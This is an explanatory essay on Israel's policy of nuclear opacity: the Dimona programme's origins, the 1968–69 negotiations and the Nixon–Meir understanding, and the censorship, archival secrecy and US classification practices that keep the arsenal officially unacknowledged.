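# Israel's nuclear opacity: deterrence without open declaration

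## What nuclear opacity means and how Israel came to it

Almost all specialists believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, but Israel has never confirmed or denied it. By the usual account, it built its first crude devices in 1967, becoming the sixth state to do so and the only one in the Middle East. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the other eight acknowledge theirs. Israeli officials answer questions on the subject by repeating a pledge from the mid-1960s that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, known as the non-introduction pledge. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Israel had around 90 warheads in January 2026. They base this mainly on what outsiders can learn about Israel's forces and its plutonium production.

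### Opacity, ambiguity and deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than they would gain. A nuclear weapon deters an attacker only if they believe that the weapon exists and works, and that their attack would be severe enough for the owner to use it.

Most nuclear states encourage both beliefs through a declared posture. They test a weapon, announce that they have it, and publish some doctrine on what the weapons are for and when they might use them. The Israeli-American historian Avner Cohen, whose *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) is the standard history of the programme, described this pattern in *Avner Cohen's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The first five nuclear powers followed it, and India and Pakistan eventually did too. They kept operational details secret but openly acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

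Opacity (*amimut* in Hebrew) means having a capability that almost everyone believes exists but never officially acknowledging it. It differs from ambiguity, in which outsiders are unsure whether the capability exists. The two are easy to confuse because a government that keeps silent usually starts out with both.

The history of the pledge shows the difference between ambiguity and opacity. When Israeli officials first gave it, in the mid-1960s, Israel had no bomb and foreign governments were unsure whether it would build one. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear complex near the desert town of Dimona, told a British newspaper what he had seen there. According to *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019), a study of how Israel governs its arsenal, a worldwide consensus then formed that Israel had a small but advanced weapons programme. Israeli officials kept repeating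 the pledge, so the opacity continued after the ambiguity about the bomb's existence had ended. Some details remain ambiguous. The estimates that Cohen collects range from under 100 warheads to as many as 300.

Many writers use the words differently. Kristensen and Korda call the Israeli policy "nuclear ambiguity". An essay on the Israeli posture from E-International Relations, a website that publishes scholars on world politics, uses the same term, but it also calls the posture a "diplomatic fiction" and says there has long been no international doubt about the capability, which fits the meaning of opacity given above.

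### Plutonium and the treaty

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state that wants it has to make it in a reactor. Some of the uranium atoms in the reactor's fuel split, releasing heat and neutrons. Most of the uranium is a heavier kind that does not split readily, but when one of its atoms absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium within days.

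The plutonium is then a small impurity in intensely radioactive fuel and must be extracted before it can be used in a bomb. Operators at a reprocessing plant dissolve the used fuel in acid and chemically separate the plutonium from the uranium and waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for one weapon.

Historians pay more attention to Dimona's reprocessing plant than to its reactor because many countries have a research reactor and no route to a bomb. Some countries reprocess fuel from nuclear power stations, but Israel has never had one. In *Israel*, a 2008 book chapter, Cohen describes a plant deep underground, dedicated to extracting weapons-grade plutonium, and thinks nothing else could reveal the founders' intentions so clearly. He is inferring the plant's purpose from its design, but the inference is strong because it is hard to find other reasons to build such a plant and bury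 it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, after Israel had reportedly built its first devices. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify this. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology.

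Israel had no acknowledged nuclear explosion before the NPT's cut-off date, or since, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It would have to give up whatever it has and let inspectors into Dimona. Cohen writes that Israel had concluded by the mid-to-late 1970s that the treaty's obligations were incompatible with its programme. In public, its officials instead say that the treaty's safeguards are too weak, that a hostile state could abuse membership to develop weapons, and that a country whose neighbours do not recognise it cannot rely on such a system for its survival. Iraq's record gives this complaint some support, since Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme. In place of the NPT, Israel endorses a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but only after the states of the region have recognised one another and made peace. As Cohen points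 out, this position allows Israel to explain why it stays outside the treaty without admitting that there is anything to inspect.

### From Ben-Gurion's idea to the devices of 1967

The programme began with David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister. In Cohen's reconstruction, Ben-Gurion expected the Arab states to accept the outcome of the 1948 war only once they were convinced that force could not reverse it, and he expected more wars before then. He particularly feared a coalition of Arab armies too large for Israel's conventional forces to deter. No great power was obliged by treaty to aid Israel, and Ben-Gurion took the Holocaust as proof that Jews could not leave their survival to others. Science was the one field in which a small, poor country might make up for its lack of people and land.

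In 1952 David Ben-Gurion secretly founded the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission and appointed the scientist Ernst David Bergmann to lead it. A few years later Shimon Peres, the young chief administrator of the Defence Ministry, took over running the project.

Israel got its reactor from France. NTI's *Israel Nuclear Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, records that Israeli scientists went to French nuclear centres in the summer of 1955, knowing explicitly that they would be working towards an Israeli nuclear device. In October 1956, French, British and Israeli officials met at Sèvres, outside Paris, to plan their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and France agreed in principle at the meeting to sell Israel a research reactor. Historians disagree about whether France agreed to the sale in return for Israel's part in the war. In *Israeli Nuclear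 Weapons and War in the Middle East*, a thesis by a US Air Force officer, Harden (1997) presents it as a straightforward exchange. Cohen's view, as NTI reports it, is that the reactor was an implicit incentive for both countries and not a formal condition. France and Israel concluded the main agreements in October 1957, for a larger reactor than the one they had discussed at Sèvres. The contents remain secret, so historians cannot use them to settle the disagreement. Construction at Dimona started in 1958.

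Ben-Gurion told very few people about Dimona and bypassed his generals, nearly all of his cabinet and the parliamentary committees. Most of the early money came from fund-raising outside the state budget. Peres admitted decades later that this was irregular and possibly illegal. Ben-Gurion seems to have described Dimona to the colleagues who knew about it as infrastructure, an option for future leaders, and never as a decision to build a bomb.

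By 1962 Ben-Gurion could no longer put off deciding what the nuclear option was for, so he called a small closed meeting of senior politicians. One camp, represented by Peres, wanted the armed forces to move towards nuclear deterrence. The other, led by Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, wanted to keep them conventional. Ben-Gurion refused extra funds for the nuclear project and gave the army a new armoured brigade, but he let the work at Dimona be completed and approved a costly missile contract with the French firm Dassault. Allon and Galili thought they had won. In Cohen's judgement the compromise was more pragmatic than doctrinal, but it had the lasting effect of keeping the army conventional and the nuclear programme in civilian hands under the prime minister, as a kind of insurance policy.

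A small group of Israeli intellectuals was meanwhile arguing against the bomb. They reasoned that if Israel built one, its enemies would too, and Israel, as the smaller and more crowded country, would be in far more danger than before. They lost, and their movement faded after 1967, but Cohen thinks their worry continued to influence the policy. Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963 to 1969, continued to fund the research. He also gave the non-introduction pledge and forbade a full-yield test, an explosion at the weapon's design power, because a test would have made the pledge worthless.

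Cohen found in his 1998 book that Israeli technicians assembled two or possibly three nuclear devices during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War of June 1967, and most later accounts repeat this. The devices were improvised and untested. Cohen said in his National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that Israel could not have put one on a missile or an aircraft, but could have taken one somewhere and set it off as a demonstration.

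The pledge and Israel's absence from the NPT are on the public record, and nobody disputes that the reactor exists. The claim about 1967 has less documentary support. Munya Mardor, the founding director of Israel's weapons development authority, published a memoir in 1981 that quoted his diary for 28 May 1967. He had watched teams assembling a "weapon system" of enormous and perhaps fateful value, but he never said what it was. In 1992 the journalist Aluf Benn suggested in the newspaper *Ha'aretz* that it was nuclear. Cohen's book added an anonymous source he considered authoritative. In 1999 Cohen interviewed Yitzhak Ya'akov, a retired brigadier general who had been the army's liaison with the nuclear project in 1967 and who said he had seen the device himself.

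The evidence is a diary entry from the time, which does not name the object, and the accounts of witnesses who named it decades later. This makes a fairly good case, but it is not an official record, and the papers that set out the programme's organisation in 1966 remain classified. Cohen interviewed more than 150 people for the book and admits that some of them remembered badly. In his 2008 chapter he calls the core facts "inevitably tentative and partial". Ben-Gurion's motives are also reconstructed, from his general outlook and from what associates such as Peres wrote afterwards. The agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Harden, NTI and the E-International Relations essay all rely on Cohen for important parts of the story.

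### Cohen and Frankel's description

Benjamin Frankel, an analyst of nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new states), coined the term "opaque proliferation" in 1987. Cohen and Frankel (1990), in *Opaque nuclear proliferation*, worked it out at length. According to Harden's summary, they gave a list of features in place of a definition. A state that acquires nuclear weapons opaquely

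- carries out no nuclear test;
- denies that it has the weapons;
- makes no direct nuclear threats;
- publishes no nuclear doctrine;
- keeps its nuclear organisations apart from the armed forces and from ordinary government;
- avoids deploying the weapons with its military;
- has no open debate about their costs and benefits.

Israel fits most of this definition well, but not all of it. "Denies" is too strong for a government that neither confirms nor denies. Other states have not recognised any nuclear test as Israeli, though many suspect one in September 1979 in the seas off South Africa. Deployment fits least well. The E-International Relations essay describes a general consensus that Israel could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, with weapons on aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines, and a submarine at sea is hard to reconcile with weapons that stay in storage. In his 2019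 study, Cohen identifies keeping nuclear components physically separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them as one of Israel's founding principles, and ends by asking whether Israel still observes it.

Harden objected to the whole list because he thought it lumped together three things that usually coincide but need not: how well a state keeps its programme secret, what it declares, and how close to ready it keeps its weapons. He preferred to use "opacity" for secrecy alone. Vanunu destroyed a good deal of Israel's opacity in that sense in 1986, but did much less damage to it in Cohen and Frankel's sense, because the government still acknowledged nothing. Harden's distinctions help track what a leak changes. But he also expected that a refusal to declare would become "nonsensical" past some level of disclosure, and Israel still refuses to declare forty years after Vanunu.

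### A policy that nobody designed

Israel's nuclear opacity "was not a calculated strategy", according to the E-International Relations essay, which cites the Israeli strategist Yair Evron's book *Israel's Nuclear Dilemma* on the decisions of 1962. On this account, Israeli strategists did not weigh an open bomb against a silent one and choose silence as the better deterrent. Israel believed it needed a nuclear capability, and its scientists produced one. The United States objected strongly, and President Kennedy applied considerable pressure. For several years Israel held back from the last steps. It went ahead in the late 1960s without an announcement, and an informal understanding with Washington in 1969 made that silence the condition of American tolerance.

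Israel's opacity was also aimed at the Soviet Union and the Arab states, as well as Washington. Harden mentions Israeli fears that an openly declared bomb would lead the Soviet Union to help the Arab states build their own. Harden also mentions a statement by Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that an Israeli nuclear capability would justify a pre-emptive attack.

Cohen agrees that there was no master plan, but he traces the habit of vagueness further back, to Ben-Gurion. Peres recalled that Ben-Gurion deliberately avoided defining the programme's goals because doing so too early would have caused complications. Cohen also goes further than the essay in arguing that American pressure only partly explains the silence, which he thinks also reflects Israeli society's wish to have the bomb as protection against another Holocaust and its dread of bringing nuclear weapons into the region. That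 is difficult to test. The order of events is easier to check, and it supports the view that the policy developed piece by piece: civilian control in the 1950s, the decision to keep the army conventional in 1962, then Eshkol's pledge and his ban on a full test, and finally the American understanding. The one group that wanted to base Israel's defence on nuclear deterrence did not prevail in 1962.

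## The 1969 understanding between Israel and the United States

Historians believe that President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding about Israel's nuclear weapons at a private meeting on 26 September 1969. By this account, Israel would not test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to disarm or join the NPT. No written record of the meeting is available, so historians infer the terms from what officials wrote before and after it.

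Most of those papers are American. *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) collects about thirty of them and was published by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington that gets government records declassified. In 2014 a US appeals panel released a Pentagon file that opens with *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon from Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state. The file also contains minutes of earlier talks with Israel and much of the administration's internal argument, though the panel blacked out most of the intelligence. William Burr and Avner Cohen edited the Archive's commentary on both releases, so the usual interpretation of the papers is again largely Cohen's, but readers can check it against the papers themselves.

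### A pledge without a definition

Israel gave the United States its non-introduction pledge in a memorandum of understanding of 10 March 1965, but neither government defined "introduce". This hardly mattered while Washington thought Israel had no weapon to introduce. At the end of 1967 the State Department's Near East bureau still believed that Israel had not started a dedicated weapons programme, but by October 1968 it had changed its mind.

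Israel was then asking to buy fifty F-4 Phantoms, which were advanced American fighter-bombers. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated for the Pentagon, and Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin for Israel. According to the minutes in the Richardson file, Warnke began on 4 November 1968 by asking Israel to promise not to develop or acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles (those able to reach Arab capitals), and to sign and ratify the NPT. He argued that the sale would make the United States the main supplier of Israel's arms, a position it had tried to avoid, and so would tie American security more closely to what Israel did.

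Rabin said the next day that he did not expect his government to accept such conditions for fifty aircraft. Warnke told him that the United States had learned facts about Israel's programme that came as "a surprise and shock". Rabin asked what they were, but the panel kept Warnke's answer classified. On 8 November Rabin read out his government's reply. The government regarded the nuclear conditions as irrelevant to the sale, and offered only to repeat its old pledge and to promise not to carry nuclear weapons on American aircraft.

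On 12 November Warnke asked what the pledge meant. Rabin said that it meant what it said, and asked for the American definition of a nuclear weapon. Warnke replied that components available for assembly counted as a nuclear weapon, even if they were in separate rooms. Warnke then asked whether "not introducing" meant no physical presence, and Rabin said, "I suppose so." But General Hod, the commander of the Israeli air force, said that a country could introduce a weapon only after testing it. Rabin agreed, saying that every nuclear power had tested its weapons and that, in his experience with conventional arms, an untested weapon was not yet a weapon. He also thought that public acknowledgement was necessary, because a nuclear weapon's value lay almost entirely in deterrence and other countries had to know that it existed.

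In response to Warnke's questions, Rabin agreed that an untested device that nobody had advertised was not a nuclear weapon, but said that advertising an untested device would count as introducing nuclear weapons into the region. Warnke answered that he would treat their physical presence there as introduction, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

American officials later summarised Rabin as saying that both a test and publicity were required for a nuclear weapon to count as introduced, but his own answers implied that publicity alone would be enough. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is …*, describe his position more accurately as a test or any official public acknowledgement, and add that he called it his personal view. That position is very close to the limits that historians think Meir accepted ten months later.

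President Lyndon Johnson had told Warnke not to force the issue, so Warnke and Rabin never agreed on what "introduction" meant. They concluded the sale through an exchange of letters on 22 and 27 November because a joint memorandum would have needed a single definition. Rabin repeated the pledge in his letter. Warnke wrote in his that the United States would regard "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" as introduction. Rabin asked whether that passage had to stay, and on 29 November he told Warnke that some people in Israel feared their silence would look like agreement.

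The letters also gave the United States the right to cancel aircraft in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and Warnke made clear in his that breaking the pledge would be such a circumstance. The right applied only to undelivered aircraft. Deliveries were due to start in September 1969, at four a month, so whatever leverage the United States had would shrink from then on.

### The argument over pressure

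Nixon took office in January 1969. Warnke stayed on for a few weeks, and on 15 February he sent the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, a long memorandum urging another serious attempt to stop the Israeli programme. He thought Israel might complete a weapon within three to six months. After that, he argued, threatening to cancel the Phantoms would achieve nothing, because Israel would not give the weapon up and Washington would probably not carry out the threat.

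Laird agreed and asked for a meeting of the most senior officials. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, instead ordered a formal review, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), on 11 April. Burr and Cohen think Kissinger was responding to Laird but also wanted the White House to control the discussion. He left out the government's arms control agency, which would normally have taken part.

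Kissinger suggested that the review consider three situations: the present one; one in which the United States, but not the Arab states, knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device; and one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy weapons. He was already treating Arab knowledge of an Israeli bomb as a separate problem from the bomb itself.

Officials from the State and Defense Departments delivered their study on 30 May. They agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of building weapons. They thought an Israeli arsenal would weaken the new treaty, push the Arab states towards Moscow and somewhat increase the danger of a nuclear confrontation between the superpowers. The State Department was willing to let Israel sign while keeping the ability to build a weapon at short notice, as long as it did not complete one.

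The State Department and the Pentagon disagreed about how to get the assurances from Israel. The Pentagon wanted Nixon, or the secretaries of state and defense together, to summon Rabin and make specific demands, with the Phantoms and future arms supplies at stake. If Israel complied, Washington would promise it enough conventional arms. Pentagon officials put the chance of getting the assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 per cent, but didn't show how they calculated it.

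American officials had considered other kinds of leverage, such as opposing Israel on the terms of an Arab-Israeli peace or restricting the flow of American private capital to Israel. They doubted that either would work and thought both would be hard to defend in public. They also did not want to offer Israel a defence treaty in exchange for giving up the bomb. A treaty would have committed the United States to fight without any control over how the war started, and Congress was unlikely to approve it.

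State Department officials believed that the Pentagon's plan contained a contradiction, because cutting off conventional arms would give Israel more reason to finish its nuclear weapons. The Israelis would realise this and doubt that Washington would carry out the cutoff, especially while Arab commando raids continued. State also hoped to save its influence for the peace negotiations. It preferred to try persuasion before tougher measures, although its officials admitted in the study that persuasion had not worked so far.

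The Pentagon answered that Israel's conventional superiority was complete and would last for at least a year, so Washington could withhold aircraft for a while without endangering Israel. This was a reasonable reply, but it depended on Israel giving in within the year.

By July the most senior officials had moved towards the Pentagon's position. David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote on 14 July that the president had to choose whether "to lean on the Israelis or not to lean on them". If he did not lean on them, Packard argued, the United States would be joining a "conspiracy with Israel" and leaving its own security in Israeli hands. Packard attached a plan that he said had the general support of Kissinger, Richardson, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA.

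Under the plan, the United States would ask Israel to sign the NPT by the end of the year, confirm in writing that "introduce" meant possessing a nuclear explosive device, and stop producing the Jericho, a missile with a range of about 300 miles that made military sense only with a nuclear warhead. In private, the officials would tolerate anything short of a fully assembled device. Richardson and Packard would present the requests to Rabin without mentioning a threat. If he was unresponsive, they would tell him at a second meeting that Israel's silence raised doubts about future arms supplies, and then let the approaching delivery date worry his government.

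Nixon approved the approach to Rabin but not the use of the Phantoms. On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that the president was "leery" of it. Burr and Cohen say that it is still not known exactly how, when or why Nixon overruled his officials. They suggest that the split between State and Defense gave him more freedom to do so. He may also have cared less about the NPT than his officials did. When he decided to ratify it in February, the White House told the departments not to plan to pressure other countries to sign. He may also have accepted an argument that Kissinger set down in July.

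### Kissinger's memorandum of July 1969

Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon, titled "Israeli Nuclear Program", is the best-known document of the episode. It is undated, so accounts differ on when it was written. Burr and Cohen place it "on or around" 19 July 1969, the date on its enclosures. They found nothing in the Nixon Library file to show whether it was a working draft or a final version, or whether Nixon received it. It is therefore evidence of Kissinger's thinking, but only indirect evidence of why Nixon acted as he did.

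By their summary, Kissinger still hoped to use the undelivered Phantoms to get Israel to sign the NPT and accept that "introducing" nuclear weapons meant physically possessing them. He knew Israel would resist, but thought he could point to the treaty's loopholes, which would allow Israel to continue weapons research and development after signing. His hope of using the Phantoms is slightly odd if he wrote the document after telling Richardson that Nixon was reluctant, but parts of it may be older, or he may have hoped to change Nixon's mind.

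Kissinger also recognised that the United States might be unable to stop the programme. In that case, he thought secrecy would protect most of the American interests at stake, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He came close to saying that the real American aim was to keep Israel's possession of the bomb "from becoming an established international fact".

Much of the danger lay in how the Soviet Union might respond. The May study, rather than Kissinger, set out the reasoning in detail. In its view, Moscow already knew about the Israeli programme in general terms and had chosen not to raise it with Washington. It expected that if Israel acquired nuclear weapons, the Arab governments would demand protection, and the Soviet Union would have to respond or lose its position among them.

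The officials listed nine possible responses. They thought it extremely unlikely that Moscow would give the Arabs nuclear weapons or help build them. Their best guess was that Moscow would combine milder steps. It would announce that it had missiles aimed at Israel and might retaliate for a nuclear attack on the Arabs, give the Arab states general assurances of support, and sell them better conventional arms on easier terms. Washington would then have to do the same for its own Arab clients, particularly Jordan.

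This partly supports Kissinger's view. The officials wrote mostly about what would happen if Israel had the bomb, and less about what would happen if everyone knew it did. But if the Soviet leaders could know about the programme and keep quiet, they had some room to ignore a bomb that nobody had announced. An announcement would have brought the Arab demands into the open and made Soviet silence much harder to maintain.

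Relying on secrecy was risky because the United States did not control the secret. Warnke had warned Laird in February that the facts were still only unconfirmed rumours, and that Washington was depending mainly on luck to keep them that way.

### Three questions and a private meeting

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. They asked him what Israel had concluded from its study of the NPT, whether "not introducing" nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and whether Israel would promise not to produce or deploy the Jericho. They also turned down his request to deliver the first Phantoms in August, but they did not threaten the September delivery.

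Rabin did not answer. On 28 August he told Richardson that the subject was difficult for his government a month before an election. Richardson pointed out that the meaning of "introduce" did not seem to depend on elections. They left the matter for Meir's visit.

Before Golda Meir arrived, the State Department told the White House that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". It suggested that Nixon tell her that nuclear weapons would not give Israel the security it wanted. No one knows whether he did, because he and Meir met alone on 26 September. The American ambassador to Israel and the head of the State Department's Near East bureau spent months trying to get the notes that Nixon had promised them. When a member of Kissinger's staff took up their request in December, Kissinger wrote on it that he had never seen any notes. Burr and Cohen believe that neither country's national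 archives holds a record of what the two leaders agreed.

Kissinger forwarded Israel's answers to Nixon on October 7, and Rabin formally delivered them to Richardson on October 15.

| Question of 29 July | Rabin's answer of 15 October |
|---|---|
| What has Israel decided about the NPT? | Nothing more until a new government takes office after the elections |
| Does "not introducing" nuclear weapons mean not possessing them? | Introduction means "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country" |
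| Will Israel refrain from producing or deploying the Jericho? | It will not deploy missiles operationally for at least three years |

Rabin said that the second answer followed the language of the NPT. Because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, a literal reading would let Israel build any number of weapons without ever becoming a nuclear-weapon state. Richardson told Nixon that the reply was "not directly responsive", and that the answer about missiles in effect confirmed that Israel meant to deploy the Jericho eventually.

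Kissinger interpreted Israel's private assurance generously, arguing that a promise to remain a non-nuclear state amounted to accepting the main obligation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a note to Nixon on 6 November, he mentioned a more practical advantage: the administration could say for the record that it had Israel's assurance, which gave it a "rationale for standing down". He can hardly have taken the assurance at face value, since his own government thought that Israel might already have a bomb.

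On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". According to the National Security Archive, the White House then ended the yearly American visits to Dimona. The team that went in July 1969 had complained that Israeli restrictions prevented a full examination. The White House did not tell the officials who arranged the visits that it had ended them, and in June 1970 one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next one.

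The papers leave little doubt that American policy changed. In July 1969 senior officials were asking Israel to sign the treaty and promise not to possess nuclear weapons. By the middle of 1970 the White House had dropped both requests and ended the visits. Rabin's message is the best evidence that Nixon and Meir discussed the treaty, because he cited their conversation to someone who could check his account with the president.

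Nobody has produced a note of Meir's promise, so its content has to be inferred. The National Security Archive says that later documents "suggest" she undertook not to test, declare or otherwise make the programme visible, which fits Rabin's 1968 definition and Kissinger's preference for secrecy. It is also unclear how much the meeting decided, or whether the two leaders made a deliberate bargain. Nixon had ruled out using the Phantoms as leverage two months earlier, so Meir may have been offering restraint in return for something he had already given.

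### What each government received

Israel received its Phantoms on two nuclear conditions that it had offered itself. It repeated the non-introduction pledge and promised not to carry nuclear weapons on the aircraft. It also avoided pressure over the NPT and no longer had to host American visits to Dimona.

The United States avoided an open confrontation with Israel and, for some years, an openly nuclear Middle East. Arab governments had less reason to demand Soviet protection, and American officials could continue to promote the NPT without publicly excusing Israel. But they gave up the only form of pressure that most of them thought might work, and they now shared responsibility for keeping quiet about Israel's weapons. In October 1975, when a congressman asked what the State Department knew, its officials wanted to be much vaguer than the CIA, which believed that Israel had already produced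 weapons. They feared that a plain answer, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

Under the terms that historians attribute to the two leaders, Israel would have broken the understanding by testing a nuclear weapon or declaring that it had one, and the United States by starting a new campaign to make Israel sign the treaty or admit inspectors. It is less clear whether a leak from someone outside the government would have been a breach, because it would have revealed the programme without any official acknowledging it. No known document sets a penalty for a breach. The closest thing to one was the right in the 1968 letters to cancel aircraft, which ended for each Phantom once it was delivered.

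The non-introduction pledge could also end without a breach by either side, because Israel had promised only not to be first. Warnke told Rabin on 26 November 1968 that Israel would no longer be bound if another Middle Eastern state gained possession and control of nuclear weapons. Under the American definition, that state would not have to test or announce its weapon.

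## How the arsenal is kept unacknowledged

The 1969 understanding survives because both governments follow working rules about who may mention Israel's nuclear weapons, and in what words. The rules only prevent anyone who speaks for Israel or the United States from saying that the weapons exist, which newspapers around the world have reported for decades.

### Censorship, archives and prosecution in Israel

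Israeli journalists must submit reports on certain security subjects to a military censor. According to The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*, they may report on the country's nuclear capability only by quoting foreign sources. So an Israeli reporter adds a phrase like "according to foreign reports" to a claim most readers already believe. Editors do this even with undisputed facts. In May 2026 the Israeli channel N12 published Almagor's *The new initiative by democratic lawmakers* with a satellite photograph of Dimona captioned "The reactor as published in foreign media".

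The formula solves a problem that censorship creates. If an Israeli newspaper stated without attribution that Israel had nuclear weapons, foreign governments could reasonably treat this as official confirmation, because the censor would have read and approved the sentence. When the newspaper attributes the claim to foreigners, the censor's approval does not indicate whether the claim is true.

The army can also choose what to clear for publication. During the 2026 war with Iran, one of Israel's Dolphin-class submarines, which may be able to carry nuclear weapons, surfaced off the coast. According to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists survey described in The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026), the army called the submarine's activity routine and cleared a photograph for publication. The army may have meant the photograph as a signal to Iran, which it could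 send without mentioning nuclear weapons.

Historians face stricter rules than journalists. In an essay for the National Security Archive, Avner Cohen writes that Israel keeps its Atomic Energy Commission's archives completely sealed and has never authorised an insider to tell the programme's history. Some of that history may never have been written down. Shalheveth Freier, who headed the commission during the 1973 war, told Cohen that when the war broke out he ordered his staff to stop all written communication.

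The state can also prosecute people who reveal what they know. An Israeli court convicted Vanunu of treason after his disclosures about Dimona. After Cohen's first book, Israeli authorities threatened to arrest him for allegedly publishing secret material, though he later settled the matter with them. Prosecuting a leaker has the drawback of suggesting that the leak was accurate, but it does not require any official to confirm the details in public. It can therefore strengthen outsiders' belief in the arsenal without ending the opacity.

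Politicians can answer direct questions with the non-introduction pledge. When the CNN interviewer Chris Cuomo asked Benjamin Netanyahu whether Israel had nuclear weapons, Netanyahu answered that Israel had always said it would not be the first to introduce them, "so we haven't introduced it". Cuomo objected that this was not an answer, and Netanyahu replied, "It's as good an answer as you're going to get," according to TRT World. His wording is compatible with Israel having a bomb if "introduce" means what Rabin said it meant in 1968.

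Israeli officials sometimes hint at the arsenal. In 1960, American diplomats spotted the Dimona construction site from a helicopter, and an Israeli official told them it was a textile factory. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that in a speech on 14 July 2026, Netanyahu referred to a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. His listeners would have understood the joke, but nobody could quote it as an admission.

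### Classification in the United States

Cohen describes opacity as, in practice, a joint policy of Israel and the United States, with the United States as its guardian. Because American archives often reveal what other governments keep secret, Washington does not declassify anything that affirms it knows Israel has nuclear weapons. Cohen notes one significant exception, a 1974 intelligence estimate that confirmed Israel's nuclear status. France, Britain, Norway and Germany seem to follow a similar practice with their own records.

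In September 2012, the Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, issued Classification Bulletin WNP-136, *Guidance on Release of Information Relating to the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability*. Even the title refers only to a "potential" capability. (Many critics call the bulletin WPN-136, an error that goes back at least to the first request for it.) Grant Smith, director of a small research group called IRmep, requested the bulletin in February 2015 and received a copy with nearly all of the text blacked out.

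Smith appealed, arguing that the government no longer treated the arsenal as classified because it had already released documents that discussed it. The Department of Energy's appeals office rejected this argument in *In the Matter of Grant F. Smith* (2016). The State Department had classified one of the missing passages and still considered it classified. The appeals office withheld the rest because it would show what kinds of information the government considers classified, and readers could then compare the guidance with released documents to work out what was missing from them. The procedure was still in effect when the decision was issued in February 2016.

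Smith then went to court, where the parties disagreed about what kind of document the bulletin is. Chalk (2018), in *Declaration of Edith A. Chalk*, wrote for the department that its bulletins are internal instructions that help classification officers identify sensitive information, and that they go only to people who need them for that work. IRmep argues that this one is really a rule that stops officials from commenting on information that is already public. Gilinsky and Weiss, nonproliferation specialists quoted by Common Dreams, add that the bulletin allegedly threatens to discipline officials who acknowledge the weapons.

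The redacted copy cannot settle this. There is better evidence that officials are under pressure to keep quiet, whatever its source. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), an American investigative newsroom, found that superiors routinely admonish officials not to mention the arsenal, even in Congress, and occasionally punish those who do. This may not require a separate gag rule, because an official with a security clearance who confirms a classified fact can be breaking the rules even if newspapers have already printed it.

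American officials have still made mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that a 2008 Defense Department study on future security trends described "a growing arc of nuclear powers running from Israel in the west" to Asia. In early 2015 the department released a 1987 report that covered Israeli nuclear work, which Courthouse News' *DOD Report Details Israel's Quest for Hydrogen Bomb* describes. Smith cited that report in his appeal as proof that the secret was out. The Energy Department answered that it could find no change in policy, so a document that slips out does not change what officials may confirm.

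### The presidential letters

Since the 1990s Israel has also asked American presidents for written assurances, as the journalist Adam Entous revealed in *The New Yorker* in June 2018. By his account, which The Jewish Link summarises, Israeli policymakers came to think that the understanding between Nixon and Meir was not enough and persuaded President Bill Clinton to put it in writing. The first letter was part of the arrangement for Israel to join the 1998 Wye River negotiations with the Palestinians. Clinton promised in the letter, according to former officials, that no future American arms-control initiative would detract from Israel's "deterrent" capabilities.

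George W. Bush signed a similar letter, and Barack Obama signed an updated version. *Trump signed letter declining to press Israel on nuclear question* (Wilner, 2018) reports that when Donald Trump took office in 2017, the Israeli ambassador, Ron Dermer, went to the White House to arrange for Trump's signature and stressed the need for secrecy. Very few American officials had known about the earlier letters, and Trump's staff could not find them. Some resented the pressure to sign quickly, but Trump signed.

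The two governments disagree about what the letters mean. Israeli leaders regard them as a promise not to press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons while it faces threats to its existence. The Forward's *Revealed* reports that American officials told Entous the letters are less explicit and not binding. The word "deterrent" lets a president reassure Israel about its nuclear weapons without writing that it has any.

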